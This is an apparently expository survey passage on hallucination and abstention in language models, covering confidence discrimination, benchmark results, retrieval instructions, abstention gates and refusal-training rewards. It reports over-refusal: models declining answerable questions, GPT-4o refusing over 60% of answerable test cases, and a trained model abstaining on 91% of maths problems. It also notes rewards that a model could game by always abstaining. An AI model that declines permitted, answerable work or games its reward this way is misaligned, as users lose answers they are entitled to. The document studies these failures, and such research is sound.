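To apply a threshold, a model needs a confidence score for each answer. These scores can be calibrated, meaning that answers with a confidence of 0.6 are right 60% of the time and so on, but still be useless for deciding which questions to decline. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but it answers everything with *L* = 1 and nothing with *L* = 3.

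Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that is always wrong but has no calibration error because it always reports 0% confidence.

The model in the first example lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant score of 0.6 has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance. If a model instead gave every right answer a score of 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50, its scores would be badly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 1.0. A developer who noticed the pattern could set the cut-off between the two scores and remove every error without losing any right answers.

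### The price of a lower error rate

Yona and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many right answers a model loses when its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 75% of them right, and drew a confidence score for each. Right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, but the two distributions overlapped. They chose the distributions to resemble confidence scores that *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* had measured in real models. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any loss had to come from the overlap.

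With an AUROC of 0.71, the simulated model had to discard 52% of its right answers to cut wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5%. Yona and colleagues also give the share of right answers lost at higher AUROCs, and the table converts their percentages into answers per 1,000 questions.

| AUROC | Right | Wrong | Declined | Utility cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 750 | 250 | 0 | 0% |
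| 0.71 | 360 | 50 | 590 | 52% |
| 0.85 | 540 | 50 | 410 | about 28% |
| 0.95 | more than 710 | 50 | fewer than 240 | under 5% |

At 0.71, the model would have correctly answered 390 of the 590 questions it declined, or about two thirds. Many of those answers would have been worth giving as probable conclusions.

The 5% target is also less strict than it sounds, because it is a share of all questions, including the declined ones. Of the 410 answers the model still gives, 50 are wrong, which is 12%. The same two distributions imply that reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would mean discarding about 97% of the correct answers. The distributions overlap even at the top of the scale, so some of the most confident answers are still wrong.

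Yona and colleagues chose the amount of overlap in their simulation, so it can't show that real models have this much. For evidence about real models, they rely on published AUROC measurements, most of which fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. One method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of doubt. Its AUROC averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. AUROC was at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini when writing biographies. Those two models are now old, so the range may be out of date.

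### Is the missing signal there to be found?

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models have a "discrimination gap", meaning they may be fundamentally unable to separate what they know from what they get wrong. On this view, models have improved on factual questions mostly by learning more facts and only a little by recognising where their knowledge ends. A developer who wants very few errors must then give up many correct answers, which most developers are unwilling to do. Yona and colleagues prefer that the model still give doubtful answers but express its doubt.

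Several findings support the conjecture:

- Probes, which are small classifiers that try to read from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, often fail on kinds of questions they were not trained on.
- Models make some errors with high internal confidence, so a cut-off on confidence can't catch them.
- In an experiment by Joglekar and colleagues, models learned to confess to deliberate rule-breaking, but the training did not carry over to hallucinations.
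- On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors. The more reliable ones declined a lot, and no model combined high accuracy with few errors.

Some research suggests that models represent truth internally, in which case better probes could recover a signal that current methods miss. Yona and colleagues respond that this would require a single representation of truth that covers the whole range of rare facts. They doubt that one exists but still think it is worth looking for.

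A failed probe doesn't prove that a model's internal states lack any sign of an error, because the next probe might find one. When a model invents a birthday it never saw, it is guessing rather than remembering. A database records that difference perfectly, and I see no reason in principle why a neural network couldn't learn to register it too. A falsehood that the training text repeated many times would be harder to detect, since the model may have stored it the same way it stores facts.

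When a model infers from incomplete evidence, some of the gap comes from the missing evidence rather than the model. In the earlier example, 96% of the Flemish students speak both Dutch and French. If that is all anyone knows, the right confidence that any given student speaks both is 0.96. An ideal reasoner would therefore have perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, and no probe could identify the 4% who do not speak both.

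### What current models achieve

Newer results on factual recall allow a partial test of the conjecture. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. At launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

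Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports three figures for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, whether it was wrong, partly right or declined to answer.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

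The hallucination rate is not the share of a model's answers that are wrong, and a model can get a very low rate by declining nearly every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded on the original test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The net score is harder to game, because a model that always declines gets zero. But it sets *L* to 1, which suits only users for whom an error does as much harm as a right answer does good.

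Any two of the three figures are enough to work out the full results. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46 in the table of early November 2026, so it gave wrong answers to 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *a* is its accuracy, then

*a* − 0.11(1 − *a*) = 0.54

which gives an accuracy of 58.6%, with wrong answers to 4.6% of all questions. The table below uses these calculated values, which could be off by about a point because the published figures are rounded. The scores at *L* = 9 could be off by several points more.

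| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Score at *L* = 0 | 68 | 59 |
| Score at *L* = 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score at *L* = 3 | 2 | 45 |
| Score at *L* = 9 | −130 | 17 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. Its score also includes answers from another Claude model, because Anthropic's system passes some questions to that model for safety reasons. The table predates Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

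The two models learned different facts, so the nine-point difference in accuracy doesn't measure how many correct answers Gemini 4 Carbon lost by declining to answer. If it had to answer every question, it might get more or fewer than 68% right. Comparing successive models from one company reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the newer model has usually learned more facts.

Newer models have given fewer wrong answers, with accuracy falling slightly in one case and rising in another. In the results that Artificial Analysis published for the original test in March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 56% and a net score (right minus wrong answers) of 16, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 55% and 33. Wrong answers therefore fell from 40% to 22%, while right answers fell by one point. With the overlap in Yona and colleagues' simulation, that large a cut in wrong answers would have lowered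 accuracy by about nine points. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, declined to answer less often than Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy on the original test rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers each increased by 1.8 points, so the net score did not change.

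These results count against the conjecture's claim that progress has come mostly from learning more facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain came almost entirely from making fewer errors, with no rise in accuracy. But the results don't show that the discrimination gap has closed. A newer model can lose many correct answers by abstaining while its accuracy falls only slightly, or even rises, because it also knows more.

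To measure how many correct answers a model loses by declining, we need its accuracy when it has to answer every question, as in the GPT-5-mini experiment. If we treat answering as high confidence and declining as low confidence, GPT-5-mini's choices had an AUROC of about 0.73, well within the range that Yona and colleagues describe. We don't have the forced-answer accuracy for Gemini 4 Carbon, and the result depends on it. If the model would get 68% right when forced to answer, it loses 14% of its correct answers by declining, and its AUROC is about 0.86, slightly above the range. If it would get 75% right, it loses 22%, and its AUROC is 0.80, no better than older models. Running it on the same questions with an instruction to guess would show which accuracy is closer.

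## Answering only from supplied documents

A model that can't recall a fact can look it up instead of guessing or declining to answer. Developers of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems usually instruct the model to answer only from the retrieved documents. The number of sound inferences this prevents depends on what the search finds and how literally the model interprets the instruction.

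### From question to checked answer

Suppose a user asks which country Ali lives in. According to one document, Ali lives in Paris. According to another, Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille last weekend. The country is in neither document, but Ali almost certainly lives in France, because no train runs from Paris, Texas, to Marseille. The example comes from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A typical system would handle it in five steps, each of which can introduce a false statement or lose the inference.

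1. The system turns the question into a search query. A query about where Ali lives matches the first document but may miss the one about the train. A looser query may return documents about a different Ali.
2. The search program returns a fixed number of passages, often about 500 tokens long. If the train journey is not among them, the model has no way of knowing that it exists.
3. The system puts the instruction, the question, the passages and any earlier conversation into the prompt. The instruction determines whether the model may combine the two documents. The earlier conversation may contain the model's own mistakes, which it can then repeat.
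4. The model writes an answer from the passages and from its parametric knowledge. It can fill a gap in the passages with something it remembers or with an invention.
5. A checking program compares each claim with the passage it cites. A strict checker of the kind described earlier would remove "France", because the passages don't entail it.

Long documents are a particular problem at the second step. For *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) split large tables into several passages and shuffled them, as a real search program might. Nearly all the models they tested then failed to find the relevant figures, and often declined to answer even though the prompt contained all the evidence. Access rights can also remove evidence. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) describes company systems that correctly hide files a user isn't allowed to read, then give an answer that looks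 complete even though it leaves those files out.

When a system replies that the evidence is insufficient, the last step may be the cause. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates cases in which the judging model abstained from cases in which a validation rule overrode its verdict. A developer who wants to recover lost inferences needs to know which happened, because a better model won't help if a rule discards its conclusions.

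### What search does and doesn't fix

Retrieval is much better at preventing invented references than at preventing invented content. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Except in programming, the models being tested had to cite a source for their factual claims. A judge based on GPT-5-mini then looked up each cited source, read the full text where it could, and checked whether the source existed as described and supported the claim. A claim that failed either test counted as a hallucination.

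For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately:

| Model | Faulty reference, without → with search | Unsupported content, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |

Search removed about four fifths of the faulty references for both Claude and GPT-5.2. It removed 65% of Claude's content failures but only 30% of GPT-5.2's. In most of the remaining errors, the model cites a real paper for something that isn't in it. In one example, a model cited the right paper for the claim that the question set SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, but SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

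These failures happened partly because many research papers are PDF files, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links their search returned. Fan and colleagues suspect that Claude did better because it cited encyclopaedic pages more often, while GPT-5.2 more often chose research papers. Better tools for reading documents should therefore reduce such failures.

Search cut the average hallucination rate across all four subjects from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2. But the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal questions, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and for Claude on programming, from 25.7% to 29.0%. Both models are about a year old.

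The judge could only mark content as supported or unsupported, so it could not distinguish a reasonable inference from an invention. Some of Claude's remaining 29.5% may be conclusions that a careful reader of the cited source would also draw. The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of its content verdicts and 97.0% of its reference verdicts.

### Three instructions

Models add unsupported content even when given documents, so developers try to restrict them with instructions. An instruction can allow only what the documents state, also allow what follows from them, or allow information from the model's training as well. The table shows what a model would answer about Ali's country if it followed each instruction perfectly.

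| Documents supplied | Only what is stated | What follows from the documents | Anything the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali lives in France. | France | France | France |
| Ali lives in Paris and took the train from there to Marseille. | Can't tell | France | France |
| Ali lives in Paris. | Can't tell | Depends on the support required | France |
| Ali plays chess. | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell, or an invented country |

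The strictest instruction rules out a good answer in the second and third rows. The most permissive one allows both but gives no protection in the fourth. The middle instruction looks best, but it leaves the model to judge how much support is enough, and the third row shows how much that judgment matters. Paris in France has about two million residents and Paris in Texas about 25,000. Based on population alone, someone who lives in one of the two has about a 99% chance of living in France.

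*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) includes a middle-ground instruction for questions about quantities. The model must give an exact count if it can derive one from the retrieved snippets without outside knowledge. If the snippets contain only examples, ranges or partial lists, it must reply that the evidence doesn't settle the exact count. This lets the model deduce a count but not invent one. However, a model that follows the instruction to the letter may omit a useful conclusion, such as that there are at least twelve sites when a partial list names twelve.

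Developers often don't specify which of the first two instructions they mean. For example, Itai and colleagues told models to answer from the given context and to say that they couldn't answer when it lacked supporting evidence. They didn't specify whether "supporting evidence" included cases like the train to Marseille, so that was left to the model.

### When the documents are not sufficient

Joren and colleagues tried to define when a model has enough evidence to answer. In their definition, a question has sufficient context if some answer is plausible given the documents. "Plausible" here means an answer of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The answer need not be true, since a document can be wrong. The test also doesn't require knowing the answer in advance, whereas an entailment check starts from a particular answer.

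The definition lets a model combine several facts but not supply missing connections. The fact that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer a question about Bob's birthplace. It becomes sufficient if other passages identify his mother as Alice and state that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Joren and colleagues, however, accept evidence that falls short of strict entailment. They classify the train to Marseille as sufficient because it makes France "almost certain". They classify "Ali lives in Paris" on its own as insufficient, although it also makes France nearly certain. Their labels therefore depend on both how probable the answer is and whether the documents address an ambiguity.

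To apply the definition at scale, they showed Gemini 1.5 Pro one example and asked it whether the context was sufficient. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. An entailment model agreed on 83%, even though it also received the correct answer.

Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35–62% of cases with insufficient context. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, for instance on yes-or-no questions. Others came from the models' memory, which they think is the main explanation. But with insufficient documents, models also correctly answered some questions they had failed without any documents, so the text was helping them.

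In one such case, the question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the documents, this was a video game and Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons. No document placed the game in the Mickey Mouse series, so the model had to infer that from the title.

A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers, 35 to 62 for every 100 such questions. Developers might accept that loss because of the second finding, that models with insufficient context gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several facts.

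Adding documents also made models answer more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and on 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that fall is expected, because the documents answered some of the questions. Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of text also raised the models' confidence. However, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know* reports that when every retrieved document was irrelevant, some models refused questions they could have answered.

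Joren and colleagues predict whether an answer is wrong by combining a label for whether the documents are sufficient with the model's own confidence estimate. The system abstains when the predicted risk is too high. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. On one set of questions, the label didn't help Gemma, probably because the model got so few right.

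This approach keeps a correct answer that the documents only partly support. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, instead treat a correct answer without explicit evidence as a flaw that training should remove, along with fabrication. Their standard, like George and Stuhlmüller's strict rule, suits users who need to check each answer against its source.

Newer models still answer too readily when the documents lack the answer. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models real questions from company search logs, along with documents that were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, declining in 42.7% of cases, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined in 6.6%. The test counts every answer as a failure, though some may have been true or reasonable inferences, so its results can't be used to update the 35–62% figure.

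### Answerable questions that models decline

Over-abstention, the opposite error, measures lost inference more directly. Itai and colleagues used 54 Japanese questions designed by three native speakers. The questions were about invented companies, products and people, so models couldn't answer from memory, and the relevant documents always supported an answer. Many answers required a short deduction. In one, Company X ranked second in 2025, up one place from 2024, and Company Y ranked first in 2024. A model asked which ranked higher in 2024 has to work out that X was third.

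They then created 60 questions that a model should not answer, mostly by removing the relevant documents from the original 54, and translated the whole set into English. The table shows five of the 15 models, and its last two columns combine both languages.

| Model | Answerable questions declined, Japanese | English | Both | Unanswerable questions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 25.9% | 95.8% |
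| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4% | 22.2% | 21.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5 | 3.7% | 9.3% | 6.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 9.3% | 4.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 82.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the 15 models at declining unanswerable questions. Across both languages, it handled five more of the 120 unanswerable questions correctly than GPT-5 did, but it also declined 21 more of the 108 answerable ones. Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both kinds of question, and Itai and colleagues attribute its over-abstention to weak reasoning. A model that can't work out the 2024 ranking may answer that the documents don't contain it.

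All 15 models date from August 2025 or earlier, and the question set is small, so the figures are weak evidence about today's models. The figures also cover only questions that the documents answer conclusively. A model that declines a quarter of those would probably decline a larger share of questions whose answers the documents only make likely.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to small defects in the evidence. The researchers took 100 questions with passages that all their leading models could answer, and used language models to introduce a defect into each, such as an ambiguity, a contradiction or a missing fact. The defects came in three strengths. A competent reader should still be able to answer at the lowest strength, while a model should refuse and give the right reason at the other two.

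GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the cases it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable cases, with a correlation of −0.78. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best balance on single passages, where it refused correctly and for the right reason in 73.0% of cases. That rate fell to 36.1% with several documents.

Whether a defect is slight or serious is a matter of judgement, though. The models used to vet the test cases often gave conflicting verdicts, and Muhamed and colleagues kept only the cases that all of them approved. A human expert accepted 93.1% of a sample of the single-passage cases. Some of GPT-4o's false refusals may be disputable, but 60% is far too many for disputed cases to explain.

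### An instruction and a gate

A developer can also leave the decision to abstain to a separate program. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested both an instruction to abstain and a gate that blocks weakly supported answers. The gate computes a support deficit from three scores between 0 and 1:

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

- *A* is the share of three attempts that agree with the majority answer.
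- *P* measures how similar the answer remains when the question is reworded.
- *C* is the share of the answer's content words that can be traced to the supplied text.

The gate blocks any answer with a deficit above 0.55. A sound inference can pass even if it shares no words with the documents. For example, if a model always answers "France", *A* and *P* are both 1 and *C* is 0, so the deficit is only 0.33. A fabrication that the model repeats just as consistently would also pass.

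Hintsanen wrote 50 questions, ten for each of five situations, and ran them on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results for four of the situations.

| Method | Right answers when answerable | Fabrication: sources conflict | Fabrication: text on topic but without the answer | Fabrication: user demands an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 30% | 50% |
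| Instruction | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gate | 100% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Both | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gate failed when two sources disagreed. The model followed one source throughout, so its answers were consistent and their words appeared in the text. The lowest scores Hintsanen reports for these cases are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, and even these give a deficit of 0.54, just under the limit.

The instruction prevented every fabrication by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, but each model then declined one of the ten answerable questions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Hintsanen concludes that systems need both the instruction and the gate, but in the main test, adding the gate changed nothing for the two GPT-4o models and raised GPT-3.5-turbo's overall accuracy only from 94% to 96%.

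The gate was more useful in a second test, in which models received 100 questions with no documents. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained as instructed on only 62, and the gate blocked every answer it gave to the rest. A gate therefore helps most with models that follow instructions poorly. All three models were old when the study appeared.

### Grading the evidence

Most of these tests treat evidence as present or absent, so they have no category for a conclusion that the documents only make likely. *SURE-RAG* (2026), for example, includes test cases with partial evidence, created by removing at least one of the facts needed for the answer, but gives them the same "insufficient" label as cases with only irrelevant documents. Training a system on these labels would not teach it to treat the Mickey Mouse question differently from one that the documents don't address at all.

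Hantian Zhang and Wentai Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (2026) uses five grades instead, including one for partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer. That grade is the closest any of these tests comes to "made probable" in the scale for Greg and Betsy's conversation. Mohammadi (2026) reports in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* that Zhang and Wu found models answered too often when the evidence conflicted.

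Mohammadi, an independent researcher, ran a pilot study of what models do when the documents cover only part of a question. It used five scenarios about UK immigration, studying abroad and software, each with a three-part question. For example, a user might ask whether they must pay the UK's immigration health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. Mohammadi ran each scenario with six versions of the reference material, which covered one, two or all three parts. Across the resulting 30 cases, the material covered 50 parts and left 40 uncovered.

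The partial versions were meant to invite a wrong conclusion. In the surcharge scenario, one version states that the user must pay and that family members have the same entitlement to the National Health Service, but it omits what the payment covers. A model might conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family. This is close to the truth but too strong, because people who have paid the surcharge still pay for some services, such as dental treatment.

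Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B five times on each case. The default prompt supplied the material without restricting its use. A second version added one sentence, which told the model to answer only from the material and to say so where it didn't cover a part. Claude Haiku 4.5 also acted as judge and gave these results:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5, default | With the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, default | With the instruction |
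|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts answered, but with an unsupported addition | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| All parts handled correctly | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |

One sentence removed nearly all the gap-filling. The rate of covered answers did not fall for Claude but fell by about six percentage points for Llama, which again suggests that weaker models lose more of these answers when made more cautious.

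By contrast, an explicit instruction about missing information significantly improved only two of 13 models in Miao and colleagues' tests. Their prompts combined that instruction with many others about format, role and citation, and the best model met every requirement in only 26.8% of cases with noisy documents. They also used different questions with and without the instruction, whereas Mohammadi changed only one sentence. A model may follow a single clear instruction much better than one item in a long list.

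Most of the errors that remained under Mohammadi's instruction were exaggerations, in which the model removed doubt that the documents had rightly expressed. The material might state that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, and the model would tell the user they need 6.5. It turned "Many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "no". *BLUFF-1000* similarly reports that RAG systems often fail to soften their wording when the evidence gets worse.

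Exaggerations are also hard to count. When Mohammadi replaced the judge with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the measured rate of unsupported additions under the instruction rose from 2% to 17% for Claude Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama. With the default prompt, the first judge rated Claude Haiku clearly above Llama overall, but the second found no difference between them. Mohammadi checked 30 verdicts from the instructed runs by hand and agreed with 20 of the first judge's and 22 of the second's. Most of the disagreements were about whether an answer had exaggerated the material.

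These results do not rule out a downside to the instruction. Mohammadi's scoring counts an unsupported claim against the model even if the claim is correct. Some of the 140 claims that Claude Haiku made about parts the documents did not cover were probably correct, though the study does not show how many, and users lost those answers when the instruction took effect.

Its scoring also gives no credit for a careful inference. Hedged claims still count as claims, so an answer such as "The material doesn't say, but the surcharge probably gives you access to most NHS care" would fail, just like an invented tuition fee. Mohammadi suggests adding harder cases that require the model to combine two pieces of the material. To measure what happens to valid inference, the test would also need uncovered parts whose answers the material makes probable, and a verdict for answers that express the right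 amount of doubt.

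## Training and decoding methods that suppress unsupported text

Telling a model to stay within the documents does not change the model itself, and weaker models follow such instructions poorly. Developers can instead train a model to decline to answer, or change how it picks each word. Either approach can lower the hallucination rate simply by making the model say less.

A method can reduce errors just by making a model more cautious, so a fair comparison measures how much correct content each method gives at the same error rate. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong. If it declined to answer half the questions at random, it would get about 30 right and 20 wrong. Its errors would halve, but it would be no better at choosing which answers to withhold. A method that also leaves 20 wrong answers but keeps 50 right ones has improved the model.

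### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Refusal-aware fine-tuning, or R-tuning, uses examples to teach a model to abstain. A developer asks the model many questions with known answers, replaces the known answer with "I don't know" wherever the model fails, and trains the model on the result. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) sampled 256 answers to each question and replaced the known answer only if all 256 were wrong.

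The labels mark which questions the model failed but don't show how to recognise such questions, so the model has to infer a pattern, which can be too broad. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with Qwen-2.5-7B on short factual questions in Chinese. Its over-refusal score is the share of questions the model declines among those it had shown it could answer. Without documents, R-tuning raised the score from 0 to 0.105. With ten irrelevant documents in the prompt, R-tuning raised it from 0.355 to 0.678.

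They also tried in-context fine-tuning, which puts documents into the training prompts. In one version, all the documents were irrelevant, and the model was trained to give the right answer if it knew it and to refuse otherwise. The table gives right and wrong answers as shares of all questions, calculated from the published precision and refusal rates.

| Documents in the prompt | No refusal training | R-tuning | In-context fine-tuning |
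|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% right, 57% wrong | 32% right, 49% wrong | 40% right, 49% wrong |
| Ten irrelevant | 11% right, 53% wrong | 8% right, 20% wrong | 33% right, 24% wrong |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 86% right, 14% wrong | 79% right, 14% wrong | 64% right, 13% wrong |

Without documents, the two trained models make equally many errors, but R-tuning gives eight points fewer right answers, so its extra caution was unnecessary. In the last row, in-context fine-tuning reduces right answers by 22 points and wrong answers by only one. That version was trained only with useless documents, and it often declined to answer even when a document contained the answer.

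A model trained to abstain on factual questions can also start abstaining on reasoning problems. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions and then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After R-tuning, the model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Each answer follows from the problem by arithmetic, so the model abstained even when the text it was given entailed the answer.

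The refusal labels caused only part of the drop in accuracy, because ordinary fine-tuning on bare answers also cut it to 16.3%. Another version trained on the model's own written reasoning, which ended either in the right answer or in "I don't know". It kept 79.5% accuracy and abstained on 0.9% of the problems.

*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng et al., 2025) introduces Seal, a method that works on single tokens instead of whole questions. Fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't learn in pretraining can train it to make claims that what it learned doesn't support. Seal adds a "reject" token, to which the model can assign probability when a training answer doesn't match what it has learned. During decoding, the probability of this token is used to penalize uncertain continuations. The method reduced hallucination on six question sets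 with three models, and the models still followed instructions well. However, because the penalty depends on unfamiliarity, it could also apply to a sound conclusion that doesn't appear in the training data.

### Rewards for answering, abstaining and staying faithful

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A three-valued reward gives 1 for a right answer, *a* for abstaining and −*L* for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then earns more than abstaining, on average, if

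*p* > (*a* + *L*)/(1 + *L*)

This is the earlier threshold rule plus credit for abstaining. Wei and colleagues set *a* to 0 and *L* to 1, which gives a threshold of 50%.

A faithfulness reward comes from a checker that compares each claim with a source. Suppose a strict checker gives 1 for a claim the source entails and −1 for any other claim, while omitting a claim earns 0. The table shows how each reward affects an inference with a 70% chance of being true.

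| Reward | Stating the inference | Abstaining or omitting it | More profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 1, abstain 0, wrong −1 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0 | State it |
| Right 1, abstain 0.5, wrong −1 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.5 | Abstain |
| Right 1, abstain 0, wrong −3 | 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 | 0 | Abstain |
| Right 1, abstain 1, wrong 0 | 0.7 | 1 | Abstain |
| Strict checker | −1 | 0 | Omit it |
| Graded checker: twice the support, minus 1 | 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 | 0 | State it |

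Under the strict checker, the inference would still receive −1 if it were 99% likely to be true. A developer can offset this penalty with a separate reward *u* for each true claim. If the penalty for an unsupported claim is *w*, including the 70% inference lowers the expected reward once *w* exceeds 0.7*u*.

Wei and colleagues tested three values of *a* on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. The accuracy figures below are derived from their other results.

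| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 increased abstention by 9.7 percentage points and reduced right answers by 6.1 points. About 63% of the answers lost were right, as expected when the threshold for answering rises from 50% to 75%. These were reasonable conclusions that the model withheld because of the higher reward. When the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, only about 13% of the answers lost were right.

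Models don't always follow the incentive exactly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer or an expression of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer, so a model could earn the maximum reward by always abstaining. Qwen3-8B still answered some questions after training. On PopQA, 40.2% of the answers it attempted were right, up from 22.3% before training. On GPQA the share was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. According to the paper, the model kept answering because keeping its confident answers and expressing doubt elsewhere changes it least. But a reward that relies on this tendency gives developers little control over how confident the model must be to answer.

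### How a model can learn to abstain too much

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a three-valued reward, which scores correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers differently, can go wrong. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If three attempts are wrong (−1 each) and one abstains (0), the average is −0.75, so training reinforces the abstention.

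Early in training, the most common groups that affected abstention were mixtures of wrong answers and abstentions. The model learned to abstain before it had explored which questions it could answer. With the smallest batches, it soon abstained on everything. All attempts then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

KARL, their alternative, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group of attempts at a question. Abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one attempt is right, and 1 if none is. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a plain reward for right answers, so that the model doesn't learn to abstain too often.

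This protects an inference that is 70% likely to be right, because at least one of several attempts will almost certainly be correct, but it also protects weak guesses. If a group has eight attempts and the other seven all give answers, answering is rewarded more than abstaining whenever *p* is above about 20%. That threshold may be suitable for trivia, but it would be too low for drug doses.

The table shows Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine.

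| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| R-tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% |
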